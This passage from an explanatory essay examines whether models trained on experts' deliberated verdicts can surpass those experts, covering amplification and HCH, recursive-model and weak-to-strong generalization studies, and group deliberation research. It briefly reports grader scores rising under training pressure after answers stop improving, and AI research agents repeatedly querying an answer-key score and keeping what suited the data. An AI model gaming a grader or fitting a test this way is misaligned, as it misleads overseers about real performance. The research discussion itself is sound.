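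Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a similar result for language models in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Their recursive model calls itself on a sub-task in a fresh context and gets back only the answer. If the context length *S* is at least the length of the problem, the model can solve any problem that takes a number of steps exponential in *S*. Without recursion, it would need an exponentially longer context.

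These results show that small individual contributions are not a barrier in principle. But workers who each carry out one step of a program can compute its result without understanding it, and someone still has to supply the program. So adults could pass the computational threshold and still lack the ability to find good methods and recognize good answers, which Christiano needs them to have.

He later tried to define the stronger property. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation. To say when one set of estimates is better informed than another, Christiano takes the point of view of an evaluator with expectations E. Let E₁ be the system's expectations, E₂ the other computation's, and Φ any fact about the two. The system is better informed if, for every quantity *X*,

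E[*X* | Φ] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ]

Under the definition, if the system puts the chance of rain at 30% and the other computation puts it at 60%, an evaluator who learns both figures should go with 30%. Christiano called the definition preliminary. Whether a system satisfies it also depends on who the evaluator is, so a system that the evaluator trusts in this way may still be wrong.

### Questions that more thinking doesn't answer

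The example of the four-year-old is also Christiano's main reason for doubt, because a wiser version of us might think as little of our considered judgment as we do of the child's on political economy. He wrote that if there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults will fail too, although adults' considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than they are.

Some answers also depend on facts that nobody in the process has. Thinking won't establish exactly how much Mars weighs without the right observations or a way to collect them. Christiano wasn't sure that this mattered for a machine that asks people what to do, because they could tell it to run an experiment. It matters more for predicted verdicts. A million copies of the best neurologist can't work out a cardiac patient's chance of recovery from records that lack the signs that would reveal it.

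The equation can also have bad solutions. If the person always repeats *J*'s answer, every *J* is a fixed point, just as every number solves *x* = *x*. Chess has a milder version of this problem because positions can recur. *J* might say that White wins from each of two positions because White wins from the other, although the players could shuffle between the two forever. Christiano also imagined an answer that works like a virus, leading anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. He thought this extreme outcome unlikely, but didn't expect the method to avoid bad solutions by itself. One remedy is to allow only sub-questions that are smaller than the original, so that every chain of questions ends.

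Even with good solutions, Christiano came to think, amplification would eventually run into inaccessible information.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky doubted that the process would get near that point. In a written exchange with Christiano, he imagined people who know arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day and stop work at the end of it. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without calculating them all. He knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain the method to someone without calculus. Such people could mechanically run a program clever enough to invent it, but the intelligence would then belong to the program. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

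Christiano pointed to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a model for amplification. In the amplification step, AlphaGo searches through possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would pick without searching. In the distillation step, training teaches the network to pick such moves directly. The loop then repeats, and a search that uses the improved network finds even better moves.

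Yudkowsky replied that Go has an external standard that human deliberation lacks, because the rules determine who won each training game. He imagined a network trained without such a standard, which plays somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Developers could train a second network to start from the state the first reaches after 100 steps, and then run it for 200 more. It would still settle on the same answer the first would have reached, since neither network gets feedback on whether its moves are improving.

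Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each has little time. In replying this way, he assumed the threshold that Yudkowsky was disputing. The objection is also much stronger for some questions than for others. People deliberating about a chess position can work back from checkmate, but people deliberating about how much an objection damages a moral theory can correct themselves only with more of their own judgment.

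Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do well, so part of the disagreement was about whether thought can be broken into short pieces. Christiano called this the "decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle the question by finding and trying simple tasks on which they expected different results.

### Many short consultations and one long deliberation

In HCH, copies of one person may together do millions of years of work, but each copy stops after a day or an hour. Some defenders nevertheless treat HCH as a stand-in for one person who thinks for a very long time. For example, someone with years to choose a house could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare safety, price and walkability. Many copies could do the same if each checked one feature of one neighbourhood, others combined the findings, and a knockout tournament between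 neighbourhoods picked the winner.

This works because the problem divides cleanly into parts. One critic with experience of growing organisations argued that most problems don't, and that people rarely find good new ways to divide them. In software companies, a manager can explain the whole problem in detail and the engineers will still often build the wrong thing. Delegation doesn't help a person who can't tell real expertise from an impressive fake, because they would also have to judge the people they asked to judge the experts.

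Although sceptical of HCH, the computer scientist Wei Dai thought this comparison with existing organisations was too hasty. Economists blame much of the waste in firms on conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have, and HCH in theory has unlimited free labour for coordination. Another participant answered with an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating which outings were safe enough. They stopped when each of them began paying the house a fixed price per unit of infection risk. Even people with shared goals can find it hard to work out how much a decision burdens someone else. The work involved seemed less of a problem to Wei Dai when labour is free.

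Even with free labour, a copy deep in the tree might ignore its task and send back an urgent, compelling message for the person at the top. If only one answer in a million is persuasive and wrong in this way, a ten-level tree contains over a thousand of them, and each level tends to pass the most persuasive ones upward. This could happen even if everyone is honest and trying their best, and a larger tree makes it worse.

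The case for amplification would hold even if HCH couldn't match one long deliberation, as long as a large team of non-experts could equal an expert. Even that is uncertain, because knowledge that took the expert years to absorb may not be divisible into questions that a newcomer can answer in an hour.

### Experiments with people

Two sets of experiments tested this on a small scale. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes one from 2018, in which 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A problem would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. The players solved some of the problems this way, but less efficiently than one person would have.

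One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Players made progress when someone before them had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organisers drew no firm conclusion, because they couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software held people back. Many of the relays were also short, with five people or fewer in 15 of the 40 that players started.

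Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with a tree of sub-claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review rated single steps. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its tree seemed valid.

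| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Accuracy rises down the table, as it should if more levels of argument help. But the difference between the last two rows is about one claim, and Ought said that the data don't show whether they really differ. The researchers also picked the most favourable way of combining the ratings for each row after seeing the results. Three other ways of combining them gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%, whereas rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time.

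The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one case, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. Remarks scattered through the review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation could show this. In other cases the judges didn't notice that evidence was missing, which a quotation can't show either. These were failures to divide the problem well, even though one person can read the text in a few minutes. Ought hoped that larger trees and fuller rebuttals would help, but this experiment went no deeper than two levels.

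### Experiments with language models

Models can now supply the patience that volunteers lacked. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small model. It repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins the vote with probability

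*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

MAKER finished the puzzle without an error. At *p* = 0.99, a single call per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%.

By the same formula, if the model is right only 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces its accuracy to about 16%. This is the problem of shared error again, since copies of one judge share all of that judge's systematic mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues also told the system in advance how to split the puzzle into steps, which many of the relay players failed to work out.

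Yang and colleagues trained a model to do the splitting too. It learned from records of systematic searches on logic puzzles, in which the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a set of conditions. It got 98% of the easy puzzles right, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, though its training had included no hard puzzles. Guessing would score 50%. On Go with a 4×4 board, a second recursive model correctly reproduced 38.5% of searches that were longer than any in its training. A comparable model that reasoned in a single sequence reproduced 1%.

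Recursion itself produced these gains in reasoning, but they can shrink quickly as the searches get harder, as the 64% result shows. Both tasks fit Yudkowsky's description of Go, because an exact procedure supplied the training examples and determined every correct answer. Recursion also didn't supply missing facts. Yang and colleagues point out that if the answer is in a long document, the model still has to get the relevant passage into its context.

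Extra depth has caused problems on less orderly tasks. In the method of *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model calls itself on parts of a long text. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tried this with other models. On a difficult test of reasoning over long texts, one level of calls raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0% to 42.1%. With two levels, models made endless further calls and invented facts. On an easy test of finding one item in a long text, recursion cut DeepSeek's accuracy from 100% to 70% and raised the time per answer from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. These figures are rough, because each condition had only 20 samples and a single run. Still, the chess argument depends on every extra level helping, and the second level did harm in this study.

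### Why laboratories train on checkable rewards instead

Wei Dai has since asked why AI companies gain capability mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running the code the model wrote. Language models have learned from nearly everything people have written, so if reasoning could improve itself without limit, one might expect amplification to have made them much more capable than they are. Wei Dai suggested three possible explanations. Language models may have some particular weakness. Human reasoning may have one too, in which case HCH would never have worked. Or perhaps no reasoner can become arbitrarily capable just by consulting itself.

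One person replied that most of the problem is missing evidence. Reasoning can't make up for observations that nobody has made, and measuring something is often far easier than working it out by thought. Weather is an extreme case, because tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, however well the forecaster reasons. The same person thought that language models also have a weakness that developers can fix. Someone else suggested that a person who thinks about a problem for a long time builds up intuitions about it, and that these are lost when one worker passes only a written answer to the next.

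Training on checkable rewards may also be closer to amplification than the question implies. A model works on a problem at length, and training then teaches it to reach the successful answers more quickly. This is a form of distillation in which the checking program serves the same purpose as the final score in Go. The laboratories' choice of this method is therefore evidence against amplification without an outside check, but not against turning slow thought into fast judgment in general.

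No such program exists for a panel's hardest questions. Developers could have another model grade the answers, but a commenter in a related discussion expected that to work only up to a point. Under enough training pressure, the grader's scores would keep rising after the answers had stopped improving.

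## The view that a model can surpass its experts without idealization

If a model trained on deliberated verdicts outscores a single expert, the deliberation may not be the reason. In the earlier example, a single expert scores 70 on the 100 questions, and a majority vote of five experts who never deliberated scores 78.7. A model can learn to reproduce such a vote from ordinary, hasty verdicts, so one that scored 79 after training on deliberated verdicts might have done almost as well without the deliberation. Similarly, in the retina study, a vote of three specialists, taken before they had discussed anything, caught more cases than the best of them caught alone.

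A model may therefore beat its experts without any help from idealization. How much ordinary imitation can achieve depends on the source of its advantage, because some advantages disappear when all the experts make the same mistake.

### Five advantages of an imitator

Cunningham lists five ways in which a model that imitates people can outperform them:

- *Noise.* Experts' answers vary, both between people and for the same person on different occasions. A model that always gives the average answer avoids this variation.
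- *Specialization.* People write mostly about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer sounds like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. It also sounds like an astrologer on astrology.
- *Interpolation.* A model can combine what different people know. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text. It could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could.
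- *Priors.* A model may generalize better than people do from the same observations. Research going back to the 1950s found that simple linear formulas can beat experts at clinical judgments that depend on a few cues.
- *Tacit knowledge.* People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't have produced. Models trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may have been aiming at something different from what the raters wanted.

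Cunningham thinks only the last three could produce a better answer than every expert gives, and he found little clear evidence of it happening.

One of his hypothetical examples shows how a model trained on verdicts could fail to use such an advantage. Suppose a language model has learned a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If it is completing the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it will use the cycle, because the cycle helps to predict observations. If someone asks it where Venus will be on that date, it will answer as an astronomer would, without the cycle. Predicting a verdict is like answering that question, so the model may leave out patterns it has learned that the experts have missed.

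### Why copying the mixture isn't enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when pooling lets a model beat its best expert. They assume that a randomly chosen expert answers each training question. Given unlimited data, a model that fits these answers learns the mixture

*f̄*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*),

where *k* is the number of experts and *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*.

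A language model usually samples its answer, which means picking one at random according to the probabilities it has learned. Sampling from the mixture amounts to picking an expert at random and asking them. The model's average score *R* is therefore the average of the experts' scores:

*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*)

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so this model never beats the best expert. In the 100-question example, it would score 70 no matter how many experts it learned from.

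Lowering a model's temperature, *τ*, makes it favour its likeliest answers more strongly. In the usual method, the model raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model predicts that experts choose three chess moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the first move. This amounts to a vote, because the experts' most common choice wins.

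Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can outperform its best expert at some low temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most likely answer. This happens when the model learns from a single expert who is usually right but sometimes answers at random. It also happens when each expert in a group is perfect in one area and guesses in the others, because the guesses are spread across different answers, so the specialist's answer is the most likely.

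### A chess model that beat its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on move lists from games on the website Lichess, without showing them a board or giving them the rules. Each model learned only from players rated up to a certain limit, and then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to get a rating of its own.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

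For the first of these models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, averaged over the positions it reached. Most of the improvement came from a few positions with much larger gains. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them removes most of the blunders.

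The 1500 limit may have been harder to beat because better players' moves vary less. Zhang and colleagues found that, in positions common enough to compare, the variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Three models are too few to establish this explanation. If it is right, 1500 players fall short of 2000 players mostly because they all lack the same knowledge, which voting can't supply. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their result is not evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert's abilities.

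### What a vote can add

In the 100-question example, a majority of five experts is right about an ordinary question if at least three of them are. Since each is right with probability 0.875, the chance of that is

0.875⁵ + 5 × 0.875⁴ × 0.125 + 10 × 0.875³ × 0.125² ≈ 0.513 + 0.366 + 0.105 = 0.984.

The vote is right on 98.4% of the 80 ordinary questions, for a score of 78.7. A vote of nine experts would average 79.8, close to the maximum of 80 possible given the shared errors.

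A vote can succeed even among people who are usually wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned its facts beforehand. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. After training on the writings of 100 such experts, the language model GPT-2 got over 80% of the facts right at a temperature of zero. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

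On a typical fact, about 20 of these experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 were split among many false answers. If the 80 had all believed the same falsehood, the model would have learned it. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the majority of a group of experts who are each right 20% of the time would be wrong almost every time.

### When only a few experts know the answer

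Abreu and colleagues call the effect of voting "denoising" and distinguish it from "selection", which is close to Cunningham's specialization. Selection can correct a mistake that most experts share if the few who know the right answer also say more about the subject.

Suppose nine doctors have the same misconception about the retina and a tenth, a specialist, knows better. If each of them answers once, the truth loses by nine to one. If the specialist has written 20 comments on the subject and each of the others has written one, it wins by 20 to 9. For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues showed that a model which learns their mixture can beat both only if

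E[(*rₐ* − *r_b*)(*gₐ* − *g_b*)] > 0.

Here *r* is an expert's expected score on a question, and *g* is the share of that question's training answers that come from that expert. The condition requires experts to answer more often where they are better. Zhang and colleagues' proof that a plain mixture never beats the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer each question, so it doesn't apply here.

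In the simulated world, selection worked with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they tended strongly enough to write about what they knew.

An expert panel can easily remove the signal that selection depends on. In the retina study, all three specialists graded every photograph, so none of them could reveal the limits of their expertise by skipping a difficult case. Organizers could recover some of the signal by letting experts skip questions or state how sure they are. Even then, selection couldn't help with the 20 questions in the example that every expert gets wrong.

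### Answers that no single expert had

A model that imitates experts can sometimes give a right answer that none of them would have given. Suppose one expert knows which country a novelist was born in and another knows the capital of that country. Neither can name the capital of the novelist's native country, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues call this "generalization".

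They tested it with a larger model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The model learned nearly all the single facts. Its training data also included 80,000 two-step facts for which a single expert knew both steps. On questions that needed one step from each of two experts, it answered 34% correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the result to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%.

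In this experiment, a model gave correct answers that no single expert had, without anyone deliberating. However, the experts never wrote anything false, and none had tried to answer the combined questions. A real panel would have given verdicts on those questions, many of them wrong, and training would have pushed the model towards those verdicts.

The two experts could also have found the answer by talking to each other. In some of the 12 correctable mistakes in the 100-question example, each expert might likewise hold part of the answer. A model that put the parts together would correct those mistakes without needing deliberated verdicts, and researchers who had trained it on such verdicts could wrongly credit the deliberation. Combining the experts' knowledge won't correct a mistake if the correction depends on a scan that none of them has seen.

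### Weak supervisors and strong students

A large model has learned from much more than one panel's verdicts, so it may know things that the panel doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether flawed labels can still bring out such knowledge. Their experiment at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. Then they trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

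PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image-recognition test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of about 0.42. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce the student's confident predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like predicting a panel's verdicts.

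A positive PGR doesn't necessarily mean that the student would beat a panel of supervisors. Each student learned from a single supervisor, and some of its advantage may have come from smoothing out that supervisor's erratic mistakes, which a panel's vote could also have done.

Burns and colleagues then gave students sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of mistakes. Students became far more accurate than their labels when the mistakes were random, but barely improved on them when the mistakes were easy to reproduce. In an extreme version, every question included the supervisor's answer, so the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the added confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

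This is a problem for correcting errors that human experts share. Burns and colleagues warned that language models may reproduce human mistakes much more easily than a small model's, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including common misconceptions. They also noted that their student models had already seen human-level answers during earlier training, which may have made good performance unusually easy to bring out. The image test is some evidence against this second concern, because its student models had first learned from images without labels.

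### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

Several theories hold that weak-to-strong generalization occurs because the student learns the supervisor's sound general pattern before learning the supervisor's mistakes.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simplified version of image recognition in which a dog has an easy sign, such as its face, and a hard one, such as its tail. The weak model can use only the face, so it does no better than chance on images that show only a tail. Many other images show both, and the weak model labels those correctly because of the face. A strong student trained on these labelled images also learns about the tail, and can then recognize a dog from the tail alone. Early in training, the student reached almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many of the weak model's labels. When the researchers kept training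 it until it matched those labels, its error rate rose to nearly the weak model's.

Doctors who grade retinas by fatty deposits might unknowingly teach a model a subtler sign of swelling in the same way, if the two signs often appear together. But the weak model's labels for tail-only images were essentially random, whereas doctors who look for deposits would label every swollen retina without them as healthy, and a consistent mistake is easier for a model to learn. Oh and colleagues' proof also requires images with both signs to be far more common than images with only the subtler one.

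The possible gain is limited even when training stops at the right moment. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simple networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. They calculated that the student's squared error can at best fall to the square of the supervisor's, when both are measured as fractions of the total variation in the right answers. A supervisor with an error of 10% could produce a student with an error of 1%. If training never stops, the student ends up reproducing the supervisor.

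Too many labels can do the same damage as too much training. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) considered a student that is no more capable than its supervisor and trains in the same way. The student surpasses its supervisor only if the number of labels lies in an intermediate range. It can't learn the pattern from too few labels, and if there are too many it also learns the supervisor's errors. They cite large experiments with language models in which the student's advantage also disappeared as the number of supervisor labels grew.

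So a model can beat a panel in this way only by predicting its verdicts imperfectly, which fits Friedl and colleagues' proof that an optimally trained model reproduces its evaluator's predictable mistakes. This also makes it hard to know when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap when they chose the stopping point using the correct answers instead of the supervisor's labels. Developers who have only a panel's verdicts would tend to keep the version of the model that best matches those verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

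### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers can try to discard the bad labels instead of stopping training early. *Trust Functions* (2026) argues for trusting a supervisor's labels selectively, because students tend to inherit the supervisor's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets students correct them.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a strong model to estimate whether it could already answer a question correctly. When it probably could, they trained it on its own answer. Otherwise they used the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the answers to similar questions. The table gives the accuracy of each model when GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B, a much larger model.

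| Task | Supervisor | Student trained on all labels | Student trained selectively | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Questions about everyday situations | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

The selective method helped on every task, but its PGR ranged from 0.65 on the science questions to 0.15 on the yes-or-no questions. On the yes-or-no questions, the confidence method of Burns and colleagues left the student less accurate than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues also needed questions with known answers from other datasets to teach the model to recognize when it knew something.

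AI agents have since found much stronger methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two researchers tune earlier methods for seven days on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Several of their methods compare each label with the strong model's own assessment of the example and give less weight to labels that don't fit. One keeps only the half of the labels that best match how the strong model groups similar examples.

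According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming without being redesigned. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct answers, so they could keep whatever happened to suit the data. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's own judgments well enough.

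Nobody could run such a search on questions without an answer key. Discounting labels also works only if the strong model's view is better than the panel's on the questions that matter. A model that learned from the same experts' books and articles may rate their shared errors as plausible.

### What disagreement can't reveal

Li and Cai (2026) showed in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that using experts' disagreements to work out who is reliable reveals how their errors differ, but not an error they all share.

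Suppose three clinicians put a cardiac patient's chance of recovery at 20%, 30% and 40%. If the real chance is 30%, their errors are −10, 0 and +10 points. If it is 60%, their errors are −40, −30 and −20. The estimates are identical in both cases, so comparing them can't reveal a shared error. Collecting estimates for more patients doesn't help if they could all be off by the same shift. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which every observation is the same but the best way to weight the supervisors is different, so no method that uses only the supervisors' labels can weight them well in both.

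The damage also depends on the student, which inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest error. A more capable student can learn more of the truth but also more of the panel's mistakes.

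Li and Cai's remedy is to add some correct answers. When the task is only to weight a few supervisors, the number of answers needed depends on how many supervisors there are and what their labels leave unresolved, not on the size of the student model. For macular edema, scans of some of the patients could provide those answers. Nobody can provide a correct answer for any of the 1,429 cardiac patients, and the closest substitute is a verdict from clinicians who had more information or more time.

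## The view that idealization often adds nothing

Idealizing clinicians by giving them more time helps only if it brings their verdicts closer to the truth. After another week of thought, they may give the same answer, or a different one that is no more accurate. In that case, even a perfect predictor of their idealized verdicts would do no better than a vote among the same clinicians today.

Deliberation can fail to help for five reasons. The experts may already know everything relevant, or they may lack a fact that only measurement could supply. They may share an error that discussion wouldn't correct. They may disagree about values or definitions. Or the verdict may depend so heavily on how they deliberate that there is no single idealized verdict to predict.

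### When an idealized verdict is no better

Let *P* be the panel's pooled verdict today, *V* its idealized verdict and *a* the correct answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, idealization adds nothing to accuracy if

Pr(*V* = *a*) ≤ Pr(*P* = *a*).

For verdicts given as probabilities, the equivalent condition is that *V*'s average squared error is at least as large as *P*'s.

In the 100-question example, if the 12 errors counted as correctable cannot be corrected, the idealized panel scores 80 instead of 92, no better than a large panel's vote today. Five experts who removed all their independent errors through discussion would improve on their own vote by only 1.3 points. Adding four more experts to the vote would gain 1.1 of those points without discussion.

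Researchers can put an upper limit on the benefit of deliberation without knowing the right answers, because accuracy can't rise by more than the share of verdicts that change. If deliberation corrects *c* wrong verdicts in every hundred and makes *k* correct ones wrong, *c* + *k* verdicts change and accuracy rises by *c* − *k* percentage points.

In the retina study of Krause and colleagues, discussion changed the specialists' majority grade for 113 of 1,813 photographs, 97 to a more severe grade and 16 to a milder one. Even if every change was right, the share of correct grades rose by only 6.2 points. A small gain can still matter to patients, since in 25 of the photographs, discussion led the specialists to find moderate or worse disease that their initial majority vote had missed.

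### Experts who already have the information

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example in which three people choose between options A and B. They all know the same seven points in favour of A and four in favour of B, and every point is equally convincing. All three will prefer A before anyone speaks, so a discussion can do little except reassure them. Stasser and Titus also tested a similar case.

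University students read about three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, the other two had four each, and each of the three had four bad points. Stasser and Titus call A the best candidate only in the sense that the available information favoured A. When every student read all the information, 67% preferred A. The students then met in groups of four, and 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

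A vote would have done almost as well as discussion. If four students with the same initial preferences had voted, and tossed a coin to settle ties, they would have chosen A about 81% of the time. The small gap between fast and slow judgments in Evans and colleagues' data would also make sense if extra time gave people little new information, although noise could hide a larger gap.

However, experts can overlook information that is in front of them. Three ophthalmologists (general eye doctors) graded the same retinal photographs as the specialists. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 photographs, and one specialist reviewed these to find out why. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In another 20%, the disagreement was about whether a mark was a real lesion or a flaw in the image. A second look could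 plausibly correct many of these mistakes without any new information, so deliberation is pointless only when experts have already absorbed the relevant facts.

### Facts that only a measurement can supply

People can't work out the mass of Mars by thinking longer if they have no observations to work from. The retina specialists had a similar problem with macular edema, because they had to infer swelling from fatty deposits in a flat photograph. At first, some of them counted any deposit within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, though the agreed rule was one. A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Discussion got everyone to apply the rule, but it couldn't show whether a retina without deposits was swollen. A model that predicted their verdicts after discussion would be more consistent, but it would still miss swelling where there were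 no deposits.

The obvious reply is to include the measurement in the idealized process. Christiano's version allows experiments, so the doctors could order a scan. Their idealized verdicts would then be accurate, but a predictor that sees only the photograph might still be unable to match them. Suppose 30% of the retinas with a certain appearance turn out to be swollen, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes them from the rest. The best prediction for each is 0.3, with an average squared error of

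0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

Doctors who already know the 30% figure do equally well without a model.

The predictor can do better if the photographs contain a subtle sign of swelling that the doctors have overlooked. But then developers could train it directly on the scan results, and would need experts only to read the scans. So a measurement, where one is possible, mostly replaces the idealized verdict. In cases like that of the cardiac patients whose treatment stopped, no measurement is possible, and experts can only make better use of the records they have.

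### Why groups overlook what their members know

Members of a panel often know different things, and discussion should help most when each has part of the answer. Stasser and Titus tested this by giving each student only part of the information about the candidates. In one version, each student read two of candidate A's eight good points and all four bad ones. They also read all four of candidate B's good points and one bad one. Together, the four members of each group still had every fact, and the researchers had warned the students that others might know things they didn't.

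Discussion made matters worse. The share of students who preferred A fell from 25% to 20%, and the share who preferred B rose from 61% to 75%. In this version and a similar one, only seven of 38 groups (18%) chose A, and all seven started with at least two members who already favoured it.

Psychologists call a task like this a *hidden profile*, because the best option becomes apparent only when people combine what they know. Stasser and Titus explained the failure partly by arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, a fact known to all *n* members comes up with probability

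1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

while a fact known to one member comes up with probability *p*. With four members and *p* = 0.3, these are 76% and 30%. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. The group therefore hears mostly what everyone knew and what most of them already thought.

More than one experiment has found this. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups talked much more about common information than unique information. They were also less likely to find the right solution than groups whose members all had the full information. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes add in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* that people may have too much to remember and tend to recall what supports their first impression.

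Some of these problems look easy to fix. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much the group discussed information that just one member had, so an organizer might fix the problem by having everyone read out their notes.

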